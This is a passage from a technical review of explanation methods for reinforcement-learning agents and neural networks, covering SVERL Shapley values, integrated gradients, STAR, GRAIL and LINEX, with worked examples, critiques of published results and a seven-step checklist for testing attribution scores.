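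The DQN results again show that agreement and return can diverge. The decision tree matched 78.0% of the agent's actions and logistic regression matched 73.0%, but the tree earned less than half the agent's return and logistic regression nearly twice as much. Agreement counts all states equally, whereas the cost of a different action depends on the action gap and on how often the surrogate reaches the state. A few wrong decisions just before touchdown can cost more than many during the descent. A surrogate that makes a mistake may also end up in states that the agent never visited, where nobody has measured agreement. And if the agent itself plays badly, a surrogate can gain by disagreeing with it, which is probably what happened here. (The percentages may exaggerate the gain, since doubling a low return doesn't take much.)

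High agreement can also be trivial. In both Atari games, the A2C agent took the same action in every recorded state, so a surrogate that always repeats this action agrees with it perfectly. Qian and colleagues print decision trees cut to a depth of three but report returns and agreement scores for the full trees, so the results don't show how well the readable trees describe the agent.

### Masking objects in a robot's view

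A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a perturbation score to look for a weakness in such models, then designed a correction for it.

They replaced the pixels of the object that the robot was supposed to handle with the image's average colour. They then measured how much this changed the network's internal activations h at each layer k:

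$$\text{object awareness} = \frac{\|h^k_{\text{masked}} - h^k_{\text{original}}\|}{\|h^k_{\text{original}}\|}.$$

In one model, the score rose through the early and middle layers and fell in the last ones. Zhao and colleagues concluded that visual evidence fades before the network produces an action. Their correction, STAR, leaves the network's weights unchanged and adds part of the earlier layers' updates to the updates in the last third of the layers. It adds less when the robot's recent motion suggests a delicate phase, such as turning the gripper.

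The falling score has other possible explanations. Each layer adds an update to the activations, so their size may grow with depth. If masking the object changes the activations by 5 units in two layers, and their size is 20 in the first and 50 in the second, the score drops from 0.25 to 0.10 without any loss of information about the object. The last layers may also keep a cup's position but discard details that don't affect the movement, such as its colour. Measuring how much masking changes the robot's action would be a more direct test.

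STAR raised the score in the late layers, but this is weak evidence that it fixed the problem, because STAR works by carrying updates forward from more sensitive layers. The success rates are more informative, and STAR raised their average by 4.0 percentage points over two simulated benchmarks with two models each. On one benchmark, the original model succeeded in 30.3% of attempts and the full method in 36.0%. Versions that mixed the layers at a fixed strength reached at most 31.6%, and a version without the motion signals reached 27.8%.

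Mixing the layers therefore did little by itself, and the improvement depended on when STAR mixed them. Zhao and colleagues report the object-awareness score only for the original model and the full method, so it's unclear whether the fixed versions also raised it. If they did, a higher score isn't enough to make the robot more successful. When a real robot had to put a pear in a bowl, STAR succeeded 19 times out of 40 and the original model 17 times, a difference well within chance.

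If the diagnosis behind STAR is wrong, the robot may perform worse while STAR is running, but turning it off restores the original model.

### Saliency as a training signal

*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) uses a gradient score to train language models to solve mathematics problems. It builds on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method in which the model writes several answers to each problem, here eight, and a program checks whether the final results are correct. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) in a better-than-average answer more likely and every token in a worse-than-average one less likely. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, so a decisive step in the reasoning counts no more than a filler word.

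GRAIL gives each token its own weight. If eₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t at the network's input, and L is the negative log-probability of the final result that the model wrote, the score is

$$s_t = \left\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t} \odot e_t \right\|_2 ,$$

which is a version of gradient times input. GRAIL takes logarithms and standardises them over the answer:

$$w_t = 1 + 0.5\,\frac{\log s_t - \mu}{\sigma},$$

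where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. It limits the weights to between 0.5 and 5 and multiplies each token's advantage by its weight. The tokens of the final result always get a weight of 5, regardless of their scores.

Standardising has the same drawback here as for Pensieve. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the weights unchanged, as does dividing all the differences between their logarithms by ten. So an answer whose tokens all have nearly the same score gets as wide a spread of weights as one in which a few tokens stand out.

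The score also leaves out an important effect of early tokens, because the gradient treats all later tokens as fixed. Suppose the model makes an arithmetic mistake, writes "x = 7", and bases the rest of its answer on that. A different calculation would have led it to write something else, but the gradient for the calculation doesn't include this effect. It includes only the calculation's influence on the final result when the "7" and everything after it stay the same. This might be one reason why the weights were highest near the start and end of the reasoning. Pala and colleagues attribute the peaks to how language models process long texts, and say the peaks occur regardless of what the tokens mean.

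GRAIL nevertheless raised average accuracy by about 3.6 percentage points compared with GRPO, across five models and six sets of mathematics problems. A statistical test gave a very small p-value, but it treated the 30 combinations of model and problem set as independent, even though each model's six results come from the same training run. The listed settings include only one random seed, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary if Pala and colleagues repeated the training.

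It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the scores. The main experiments didn't include a comparison with randomly shuffled weights, or with a weight of 5 on the final result and 1 everywhere else. One experiment suggests that the scores matter. When Pala and colleagues computed them from a layer near the output instead of at the input, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models, fell from 58.15% to 53.41%, below the 55.20% for plain GRPO.

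Another experiment is harder to square with the idea that the scores identify the important steps:

| Answers that GRAIL reweighted | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 55.20% | 57.72% |
| Correct answers only | 53.33% | 58.20% |
| Wrong answers only | 58.86% | 62.04% |
| All answers | 58.15% | 58.79% |

Reinforcing high-scoring steps more strongly made the smaller model worse, which suggests that high scores don't mark the steps that led to a correct result. Pala and colleagues suggest that the scores are more useful for finding errors. Tokens in the middle of the reasoning had higher weights in wrong answers than in correct ones, which they think reflects the places where the logic failed. They didn't check whether the heavily weighted tokens were near the errors. Comparing the weights with solutions in which people had marked the first mistake would test this.

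A wrong score does more damage in training than in an explanation, because it changes the model. The weights are always positive, so they can't turn a reward for a token into a penalty in any single answer. They can do so on average, however, when GRAIL reweights only the wrong answers, as it did for the best results in the table. Suppose half of the answers are correct, with advantages of +0.5 for correct answers and −0.5 for wrong ones, and the words "so" and "thus" are equally likely to lead to a correct result. If "so" has a weight of 1.5 in wrong answers and "thus" has 0.5, the average push on each word is

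$$\text{so: } \tfrac12(0.5) - \tfrac12(0.5)(1.5) = -0.125, \qquad \text{thus: } \tfrac12(0.5) - \tfrac12(0.5)(0.5) = +0.125 .$$

Training would make "so" rarer and "thus" more common, although the choice doesn't affect the result. It could also make a sound way of opening a solution rarer, since tokens near the start tend to get high weights whatever they contain. Reweighting correct answers in the same way would cancel the effect in this example, but it lowered accuracy in the experiments.

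Test accuracy would probably reveal a score that does serious harm overall, as it did when GRAIL reweighted only the smaller model's correct answers. It wouldn't reveal that the model had dropped a harmless word or a useful habit while improving in other ways. Because GRAIL computes its scores from the model being trained, a change caused by wrong scores also affects the scores used for the next update.

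## Attribution of the return an agent earns

As the noughts-and-crosses example showed, we can't use a score computed on V to determine which features an agent needs to perform well, because V is defined for an agent that observes all of them.

Beechey and colleagues proposed directly measuring how much an agent needs each feature. The researcher hides some features from the agent, lets it act, and records the return. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), uses Shapley values to divide the change in return among the features.

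### The Shapley value with two features

Let F be the set of all n features, and let v(C) be the quantity to explain when only the features in the set C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big].$$

The bracketed term is what revealing feature i adds when the features in C are already known. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in C come before i.

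With two features, the formula averages two cases. Suppose that running the heater costs 10 euros a day if the controller observes neither the room temperature nor the occupancy sensor, 7 euros with the temperature alone, 9 with occupancy alone, and 4 with both. The scores are

$$\phi_{\text{temp}} = \tfrac12\big[(-7+10)+(-4+9)\big] = 4, \qquad \phi_{\text{occ}} = \tfrac12\big[(-9+10)+(-4+7)\big] = 2,$$

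and they add up to the 6 euros that the two sensors save together.

Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions. The scores add up to v(F) − v(∅). The scores for a weighted sum of two functions v are the same weighted sum of their scores. Two features that add the same amount to every set get equal scores. A feature that never adds anything gets zero. Beechey and colleagues write that the last condition follows from the others, but it doesn't, since dividing the total equally among all features, useful or not, satisfies the other three. The uniqueness result applies only to dividing a given v, and most of the difficulty is in choosing v.

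### Three choices of v

The 2025 version of SVERL defines v for three targets. For behaviour, it is the average probability of an action a over the states S that the agent visits and that match the current state s on the known features:

$$v_{\text{beh}}(C) = E\big[\pi(a\mid S)\,\big|\,S_C=s_C\big].$$

For predicted return, it is the same kind of average, taken over the value estimate:

$$v_{\text{pred}}(C) = E\big[\hat V(S)\,\big|\,S_C=s_C\big].$$

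For achieved return, it is the expected return from s under a modified policy μ:

$$v_{\text{ach}}(C) = E_\mu\big[G \,\big|\, s_0=s\big].$$

In state s, μ picks each action with the averaged probability from the behaviour target. In all other states, it follows the original policy with every feature visible. Among policies that use only the known features, the averaged policy has the smallest mean squared difference from the original action probabilities. The averaged policy requires no retraining, so it works for bad policies as well as good ones.

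### A grid in which the targets disagree

One of Beechey and colleagues' examples is small enough to work through by hand. States 2, 3 and 4 form a column with the goal at the top, and state 1 is to the left of state 2. Episodes start in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. Each move gives a reward of −1, including a move into a wall, and reaching the goal adds 10. The agent goes east from state 1 and north from the others, so the returns from states 1 to 4 are 6, 7, 8 and 9. It spends 1/7 of its time in state 1 and 2/7 in each of the others. The features are the column x and the row y.

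The values for state 2 are:

| Known features | Probability of north | Predicted return | Achieved return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.86 | 7.71 | 6.83 |
| x only | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| y only | 0.67 | 6.67 | 6.5 |
| Both | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| **Shapley value of x** | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| **Shapley value of y** | −0.10 | −1.02 | −0.17 |

An agent that knows only its row can't tell state 2 from state 1. State 2 is twice as common, so the agent goes north with probability 2/3 and otherwise bumps into the wall on the right. It needs 1.5 attempts on average to move north instead of one, which lowers the return from 7 to 6.5.

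For the predicted return, y ranks first by a factor of more than three because the row shows how far away the goal is. For the other two targets, x ranks first because the column determines which way to go.

Although y has a negative score for achieved return, the agent would not do better without it. If x is visible, the return is 7 whether or not y is hidden. The whole −0.17 comes from the effect of hiding y when x is also hidden. The return the agent would lose without feature i alone is v(F) − v(F∖{i}), which is 0.5 for x and 0 for y. This difference shares SARFA's weakness of giving two features zero when either one is enough on its own.

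The scores can differ in sign as well as in ranking. In a small version of Mastermind, with two-letter codes made of A and B, the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue has a large positive score for behaviour and for achieved return, since it narrows down the next guess. Its score for predicted return is negative, because it leaves two possible codes and a different clue would have left only one.

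Feature attributions for behaviour and for achieved return can also differ. In another of the 2023 grids, x contributes more than y to the probability of the best action in one state, but the two contribute equally to the achieved return. Knowing x also makes the worst action more likely, an effect that a score for the best action alone does not include.

### Filling in the hidden features

All three definitions average over states that the agent really visits, which researchers call on-manifold sampling. The alternative, off-manifold sampling, keeps the known values and draws the hidden ones from the log without regard to them:

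$$v_{\text{off}}(C) = E\big[f(s_C, S_{\bar C})\big],$$

where C̄ is the set of hidden features. If features are independent, the two methods agree. If they aren't, the off-manifold average includes combinations that never occur, as LIME's samples do. According to the 2023 paper, earlier work that ran the SHAP package on agents used off-manifold approximations throughout.

The road-sign example shows how much can depend on this. A vehicle passes two junctions. The first sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The vehicle follows the arrow and ignores the distance. At the second junction, turning left earns 9, while turning right takes the vehicle off the map and earns −1. A vehicle that knows nothing turns at random and earns 4 on average, so the two features have 5 points to share:

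| Hidden features come from | Score for direction | Score for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Matching visited states | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The whole log, independently | 5 | 0 |

On this route, a sign marked 2 miles always points left, so the distance alone identifies the correct turn. The on-manifold method gives the distance half the credit, although the policy never uses it. The second row is the correct one for predicting the effect of a misprinted distance, which would make no difference to the vehicle. The first row shows which features contain enough information for someone to reproduce the decision.

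Beechey and colleagues prefer on-manifold sampling because off-manifold sampling queries the policy about impossible states, such as a right arrow at 2 miles. They also argue that a neural network tends to use every input to some degree, so being able to give an unused feature a score of exactly zero matters little in practice. I find the second argument weaker. A feature with a tiny influence on the network should presumably get a tiny score, but on-manifold sampling can give it half the total.

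Averaging a feature's on-manifold scores over the states the agent visits also fails to show how important the feature is for behaviour or predicted return. The 2025 paper proves that both averages are exactly zero, because the scores measure deviations from an average over those same states. In the grid, y's scores for predicted return in states 1 to 4 are −0.52, −1.02, 0.14 and 1.14, and their average, weighted by how often the agent visits each state, is zero. Scores for achieved return don't cancel like this, but Beechey and colleagues leave open whether averaging them is useful.

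### Scores at a decision threshold

The delivery robot example tests what happens when a continuous feature crosses a decision threshold. SVERL's published examples don't, because they use grids, dice and board games, whose features take discrete values. Suppose the robot's log covers all charge levels evenly, so that it continues its deliveries in 70% of the logged states. With a single feature, the Shapley value is v with the charge known minus v with it hidden. For achieved return, this difference equals the action gap times the probability of choosing the worse action without knowing the charge, assuming the robot doesn't revisit exactly the same state.

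| Charge | Slope of the probability of continuing | Score for behaviour | Score for predicted return | Score for achieved return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0023 | −0.70 | −2.45 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 12.5 | −0.20 | −2.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0023 | 0.30 | −0.45 | 0.6 |

The score for achieved return is zero at the threshold, where the policy's slope peaks, and 1.4 at a charge of 0.1, where the slope is almost zero. None of the three scores spikes, because they compare the current state with the whole log rather than with its immediate neighbours, and saturation isn't a problem for them either.

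The score also handles the staircase better than a map of V did. If the robot moves forward in 90% of its logged states, the distance to the edge gets a score of 0.9 × 49.5, or about 44.6, once 5 cm or less is left. When slightly more than 5 cm is left, moving forward is still better by 0.5 and the score is only 0.05, yet a 2 mm sensor error there could be just as disastrous. The score avoids the threshold problem but no longer shows what small change would alter the decision, which is the one thing steep scores show well.

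A score of zero can still mislead. The score for predicted return is zero wherever V equals its average over the log, 7.45 here. This happens at a charge of about 0.55, even though V is climbing steadily there. The score for achieved return also depends on the log. If the robot continued in only 10% of the logged states, this score at a charge of 0.1 would fall from 1.4 to 0.2, even with the same policy and action gap.

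### Learning the scores

With n features there are 2ⁿ feature sets to evaluate, and each needs an average over all states. Attributing achieved return also requires a separate estimate of a policy's return for each combination of state and feature set. Beechey and colleagues' largest exact example in the 2025 paper is 4-by-4 Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, which they describe as near the limit for exact computation.

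*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2025, replaces the sums with neural networks, in a method called FastSVERL. For behaviour, it trains two:

1. The first network receives a state in which an impossible value replaces each hidden feature. It learns to predict the agent's action probabilities in the full state. Since it can't see everything, its best prediction is the average over matching states, which is v(C).
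2. The second network outputs the scores of all features at once. Training pushes the sum of the scores in a random set C towards v(C) − v(∅), and a final correction makes all the scores add up to the right total.

Attributing the achieved return requires another network, which predicts the return for any explained state and any set of hidden features. After training, computing an explanation takes a single forward pass.

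On a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where exact values are available, the mean squared error of all the networks fell below 0.01. That still allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which is large relative to x's behaviour score of 0.24 in the grid. Errors also build up from one network to the next, since a network trained on another's estimates was less accurate than one trained on exact values.

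The method scales to larger games. On versions of Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 features, the two behaviour networks needed about 1.1 to 1.3 million and 0.7 to 0.8 million training updates respectively, with no clear increase as the game grew. An exact calculation with 36 features would involve 69 billion sets of features for each explanation. However, nobody can check the method's accuracy at this size. A low training error for the second network shows only that it agrees with the first.

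A variant drops the first network and replaces each average with one randomly chosen matching state. On the small Mastermind game, this halved the training and was as accurate as using exact averages. The variant needs states that match on the known features, which are easy to find among 53 states but much harder to find among billions.

The agent may also still be learning. When it improved quickly, the explanation networks' error rose sharply if they were updated only once or twice per policy update, while ten or more updates kept the error fairly low. The experiments cover only discrete actions. Continuous states are a key difficulty, according to the paper, because a log then contains only a sparse sample of the states an agent might visit. This affects most controllers and robots. An option that needs less computation is to evaluate only a few important sets of inputs, as Dethise and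 colleagues did when they hid 22 of Pensieve's inputs and measured the video quality.

### A policy that uses the scores

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, feed Shapley scores back into training. In an actor-critic method, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates V. Their actor compares the current state with a list of stored states and gives more influence to similar ones:

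$$\text{similarity}(s,s') = \exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i w_i\,(s_i-s'_i)^2\Big).$$

The weight wᵢ is feature i's Shapley score for the critic's value function V, or a small minimum if the score is lower. The policy therefore distinguishes more finely between states that differ in a high-scoring feature.

On Pendulum, a standard task in which the agent swings a pole upright, the average returns over ten training runs were:

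| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| Off-manifold scores | −139.8 |
| On-manifold scores | −141.9 |
| Equal scores for all features | −693.1 |
| No scores | −719.0 |
| SAC, a standard neural-network method | −160.5 |

(The paper's introduction swaps the names of its two variants relative to its equations. The table follows the equations.) The choice between on- and off-manifold sampling made no noticeable difference here. The scores greatly improved this kind of actor and brought it level with SAC, although SAC reached the solution threshold sooner. SAC took 213 seconds on a GPU, while the new method took 610 and 743 seconds on a CPU. On the simulated walking robot Ant, the new method took 508 and 876 seconds, and SAC took more than 10,000.

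It is less clear that the gain comes from knowing what matters to the return. Pendulum's state contains the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, which stay between −1 and 1, and its angular velocity, which goes up to 8. With equal weights, velocity dominates the similarity, so any weights that reduce its influence might help. Fixed weights that only correct for this difference in range would be a good comparison.

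The scores also measure importance for predicted return. In the heater example, they would give the outdoor temperature a high weight, and the actor would have to learn the same rule separately for cold and mild days. This would waste data but needn't make the final policy worse.

### Duplicate sensors and other objections

Correlated features can distort importance rankings even when the scores are computed exactly. If the heater whose sensors saved 6 euros a day gets a second, identical thermometer, the savings stay the same, but on-manifold sampling now gives each thermometer 1.83 and the occupancy sensor 2.33. Occupancy moves from second place to first only because two sensors now share the credit for temperature. Scoring the thermometers as one group restores the original 4 for temperature and 2 for occupancy, but the researcher has to know that they belong together.

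The scores also depend on easily overlooked details of v, such as how long the features stay hidden. SVERL hides them every time the agent visits the explained state. In state 1 of the grid, an agent that sees neither feature walks into the wall six times on average before it happens to go east, and the scores for achieved return are 4 for x and 2 for y. If the features were hidden for only a single move, the scores would be 0.76 and 0.10, and the ratio between them would rise from 2 to about 8.

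Neither version describes a broken sensor, which would fail in every state. The 2023 paper defines a global score that comes closer, because it hides features in every state. But it still assumes that the agent averages over the values a missing reading might have had, whereas a real controller would act on whatever number the broken sensor sent.

People can explain almost any set of scores after the fact. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues reported that a taxi agent's y coordinate contributed more to its achieved return than its x coordinate. They gave the sensible explanation that knowing y stopped the taxi from trying to pick up passengers in the wrong place. The 2025 paper reports that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates, and that x contributed more.

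They were more careful with Minesweeper, where some unopened squares with mines under them had negative scores for achieved return. They guessed that seeing such a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it. To check this, they computed the behaviour scores for opening each square, and the unopened squares had positive scores, as expected.

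## A procedure for checking a score

A researcher can check a score in seven steps, starting with the one that takes the least work. Each step tests whether the score supports a particular claim, so a score that fails one step may still support a narrower claim.

### The seven steps

1. State the question and the output scored. Write down the claim, such as "the agent braked because of the car", and check that the output has a bearing on it. If the claim is about a choice between two actions, a score computed on V is no evidence for it. The researcher should use the difference between two Q-values or two logits instead.

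2. Rescale the features to realistic ranges. Multiply each slope by the range that the feature covers in a log of visited states, for example from its 5th to its 95th percentile. For an on/off sensor, flip the reading and record the change in output. A ranking that changes counts against the score, and so does a slope that, multiplied by the range, exceeds any change the output can undergo.

3. Repeat the score at several window widths, from about 1% to 50% of each range, with several sets of random samples at each width. It counts against the score if the order or the signs depend on the width. If they differ between sample sets at the same width, the fit needs more samples.

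4. Plot the output as each feature sweeps its range while the others stay fixed. Do this from several states, because a feature may matter only in combination with another. (A room temperature of 15 °C makes the heater switch on only if somebody is home.) A high score for a feature with a nearly flat curve counts against the method, as does a low score for one that moves the output a lot.

5. Set the score beside the action gap. If the claim is about lost return, a high policy score in a state with almost no gap counts against it, unless the gap jumps nearby, as it does at the top of the staircase. If the claim is about the decision, a feature that shifts all Q-values equally shouldn't have a high score.

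6. Hide or replace the feature and re-run the agent. Substitute values from other logged states for whole runs, measure the return, and do the same with a low-scoring feature for comparison. The score is in trouble if losing the top feature costs no more than losing the other one. Hide features with overlapping information together.

7. Change the feature in the environment. Move the object or open the window, after writing down what the agent should do if the claim is right. If the agent does something else, the claim is probably wrong. A second saliency map is no substitute for recording the agent's actions.

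The first five steps need only the network and the log, unless the agent has a policy network but no Q-values. In that case, the researcher has to estimate the action gap by starting simulated runs with each action. The last two steps need a simulator or the real environment, and the last one needs an environment that the researcher can alter. Without a simulator, the researcher can still replace a feature in the logged states and count how often the preferred action changes, but this doesn't show how much return the agent would lose.

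### The first five steps on the inspection bonus

The delivery robot's inspection bonus shows what the cheap steps can catch. With battery charge x and share of parcels z, the robot's value was

$$V(x,z) = 0.5\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{x-0.3}{0.01}\right) + 4z .$$

At x = 0.3 and z = 0.5, the slopes are 12.5 for charge and 4 for parcels. Suppose a researcher concludes that the day's return depends mainly on charge.

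Stating the question is enough to show that a slope doesn't fit the claim. V is the right output, but the claim is about differences between days, and a slope describes only tiny changes.

Rescaling doesn't change the ranking, because both features run from 0 to 1. However, it converts the slope for charge into a predicted change in V of 12.5 across the full range. V never exceeds 4.5, so the slope can't hold over most of that range.

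Repeating the fit with evenly spread samples gives these slopes:

| Half-width of the window | Charge | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.9 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 4 |

The order of the features changes between widths of 0.05 and 0.1, so the ranking depends partly on the chosen width. The table doesn't show which width is right, but the sweep lets us compare the features without knowing. V rises by 0.5 as charge goes from 0 to 1, and by 4 as parcels goes over the same range. The plot also shows that the whole effect of charge comes from one step at 0.3.

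The formula contains no actions, so calculating the action gap requires another assumption. Suppose that just before the inspection, the robot can either make a delivery or detour to the charger. The detour adds 0.02 to the charge but loses 6% of the day's parcels, which lowers the return by 0.24. At x = 0.3, the detour raises the expected bonus by 0.19, so delivering is better by 0.05. The detour never raises the expected bonus by more than 0.23, so delivering is better at every charge level. The high score for charge therefore doesn't explain why the robot delivers, because no change in the charge would alter the decision. The same is true of parcels, even though they matter most to the return.

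### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

A sweep takes dozens of queries per feature, which is slow for a screen with thousands of pixels. Integrated gradients covers a similar distance for all features at once. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to satisfy two conditions that most earlier methods violated. The first is that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The second is that two networks with the same outputs for all inputs must get the same scores. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

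$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

This is the average gradient along the straight line from x′ to x, multiplied by how far the feature moved.

A function with one feature shows how this repairs saturation. Let F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero. With a baseline of 0, the path is x = 2α, and the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. That is exactly F(2) − F(0), as completeness requires. (Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, use the same example but give the score as 2, which can't be right.)

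A baseline of 0.5 would give a score of 0.5, and any baseline of 1 or more would give a score of zero. The repair works only if the path crosses the region where the output changes.

For the robot at x = 0.3 and z = 0.5, a baseline with an empty battery and no parcels gives scores of 0.25 for charge and 2 for parcels. A baseline of an average day, with half a charge and half the parcels, gives −0.25 and 0. Both comparisons are correct, but they rank different features first and give charge opposite signs. Sarpong and Commey cite work on real models in which a zero baseline and a mean baseline can give opposite signs for most features. They don't consider this a failure unless the researcher doesn't report the baseline or presents the scores as the only correct ones.

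There is no agreed baseline for images. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) mentions a black image as a recommended choice, while Sarpong and Commey say that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. On a game screen with a black background, a black baseline gives every background pixel a score of zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the agent moved left because that side was empty.

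Proofs that integrated gradients is unique don't determine the baseline either, so the researcher still has to supply it. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under four different sets of conditions.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* reports that Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral. A steep step can need more than 20. If the path runs from an empty battery to a full one, 20 evenly spaced points give the robot's bonus a score of 0.66 instead of 0.5, because one point lands exactly on the step. With 200 points the error disappears. The scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so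 checking their sum reveals such errors.

### When flat stretches dominate

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) found that the part of the path where the output is nearly flat contributed more to the scores than the part where it rises. The study used 2,500 photographs and three standard classifiers, and split each path at the point where the output had completed 90% of its rise. On average this point came 28% to 49% of the way along, depending on the network. Scores computed from the nearly flat part alone were 1.7 to 2.5 times as large overall as those from the rising part, measured by the square root of their summed squares. The full map also resembled the map from the flat part more closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the rising part.

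This is possible because completeness limits only the sum of the scores, so large positive and negative scores can cancel. Suppose two features each move from 0 to 1. Over the first 30% of the path, their slopes are 3 and 0, and the output rises by 0.9. Over the rest, the slopes are −2 and 2, and the output stays flat. The scores are

$$3(0.3) - 2(0.7) = -0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0(0.3) + 2(0.7) = 1.4 ,$$

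so the feature that produced the whole rise gets a negative score.

Using only the rising part of the path gave maps that were less sensitive to noise and did better in a test that removed pixels in order of their scores. Miglani and colleagues advise plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path before relying on the total. They also warn that computing the scores after the softmax can weaken or amplify the effect of the flat stretch, depending on the probability there.

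Integrated decision gradients, the method that Walker and colleagues propose, replaces the sharp cut at 90% with a weight. It multiplies each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point on the path:

$$IDG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

In the two-feature example, the flat stretch now has a weight of zero, and the scores are 2.7 and 0. An accurate sum requires many points where the output rises, so the program first measures the output at evenly spaced points, then puts most of its samples where the output rose most. For one picture, 50 samples placed this way gave as good a map as 600 evenly spaced samples. On three image classifiers, the method beat integrated gradients and three of its variants in tests that insert or delete pixels.

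The weighting can break completeness even when the output never falls along the path, although Walker and colleagues write that their method keeps this and the other axioms of integrated gradients in that case. For example, the formula gives F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) a score of 2 at x = 2, while the output rises by only 1. In general, the scores add up to the integral of (dF/dα)², which depends on how abruptly the output rises.

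For value functions, integrated decision gradients brings back the threshold problem. On a path from an empty battery and no parcels to a full battery and all the parcels, integrated gradients gives charge 0.5 and parcels 4, however sharp the bonus step is. Integrated decision gradients gives 6.2 and 18 if the network smooths the step over 0.01, but 43.7 and 18 if it smooths the step over 0.001, which ranks charge first. The method removes noise from flat stretches of the path by giving steep ones more weight, so a researcher who suspects a steep artefact should avoid this method.

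### Averaging slopes, or keeping the smallest

SmoothGrad stays close to the explained state and averages the gradient over N noisy copies of it:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla F(x+\varepsilon_n), \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input to make maps of image classifiers less noisy. The usual noise level σ is 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). At 15%, the robot's charge scores about 1.3 and parcels score 4, which matches the order of their total effects. Below about 5%, charge ranks first again. The usual setting happens to work here, but researchers chose it because the maps looked sharp, without regard to the width of the steps in a value function.

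Averaging also doesn't correct faults in the underlying score. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* shows that SmoothGrad applied to gradient times input still changes when the zero point of the scale moves.

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) introduces LINEX, a method that is more conservative than averaging. It draws two or more sets of points around the state and looks for slopes on which the sets agree. Each set has its own linear model, and the method adjusts the models in turn so that the sum of all the models fits that set's points as well as possible. No coefficient in any one model may exceed a fixed limit γ in absolute value. If one set's points fit a higher total slope than the other's, the first set's coefficient rises until it reaches γ, while the other set's coefficient falls and brings the total back down.

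Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, with two sets, independent features and suitable limits, LINEX gives a feature a final slope of zero if the slopes that the sets would give it separately have opposite signs. Otherwise, the final slope is the one closer to zero. For example, LINEX returns 0 for slopes of 6 and −4, whereas their average is 1. For 6 and 2, it returns 2.

In the LINEX experiments, both sets came from resampling the same points, so the slopes differed only through sampling. With enough points, both sets would give the same steep slope for charge, and LINEX would keep it. To get a smaller score near a boundary, the researcher needs sets that cover different regions. Half-widths of 0.05 and 0.3 would give slopes of 6.6 and 1.2 for the robot's charge. LINEX would then use the smaller slope, 1.2, as the score for charge, and parcels would rank first.

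LINEX was more stable than LIME on a small data set about iris flowers. The average difference between the scores of neighbouring examples was 0.319 for LIME and 0.044 for LINEX. Averaging LIME's scores over the same sets reduced the difference to 0.143, so some of the gain comes from using two fits. LINEX did significantly better in 21 of 40 comparisons with other methods on five data sets, and worse in five. On pictures of clothing, its linear model differed from the classifier's output by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.001 for a competitor that also used realistic samples.

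LINEX's caution can hide important features. Suppose the residents are most comfortable at 20 °C, so V rises with room temperature up to that point and falls above it. With one set of samples from each side, the slopes would have opposite signs, and LINEX would give temperature a score of zero in the state where the household is best off. It would also return zero at the robot's recharging threshold, where V has a slope of 0 below and 10 above. Someone looking for the places where a small change alters the agent's behaviour would need nonzero scores at these points.

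Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried LINEX on a financial institution's fraud detector. Experts found that the scores, especially their signs, made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices. This is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. The detector may have learned a relationship with the wrong sign, and a method that produced sensible signs anyway would hide that error.

### How large a change to make

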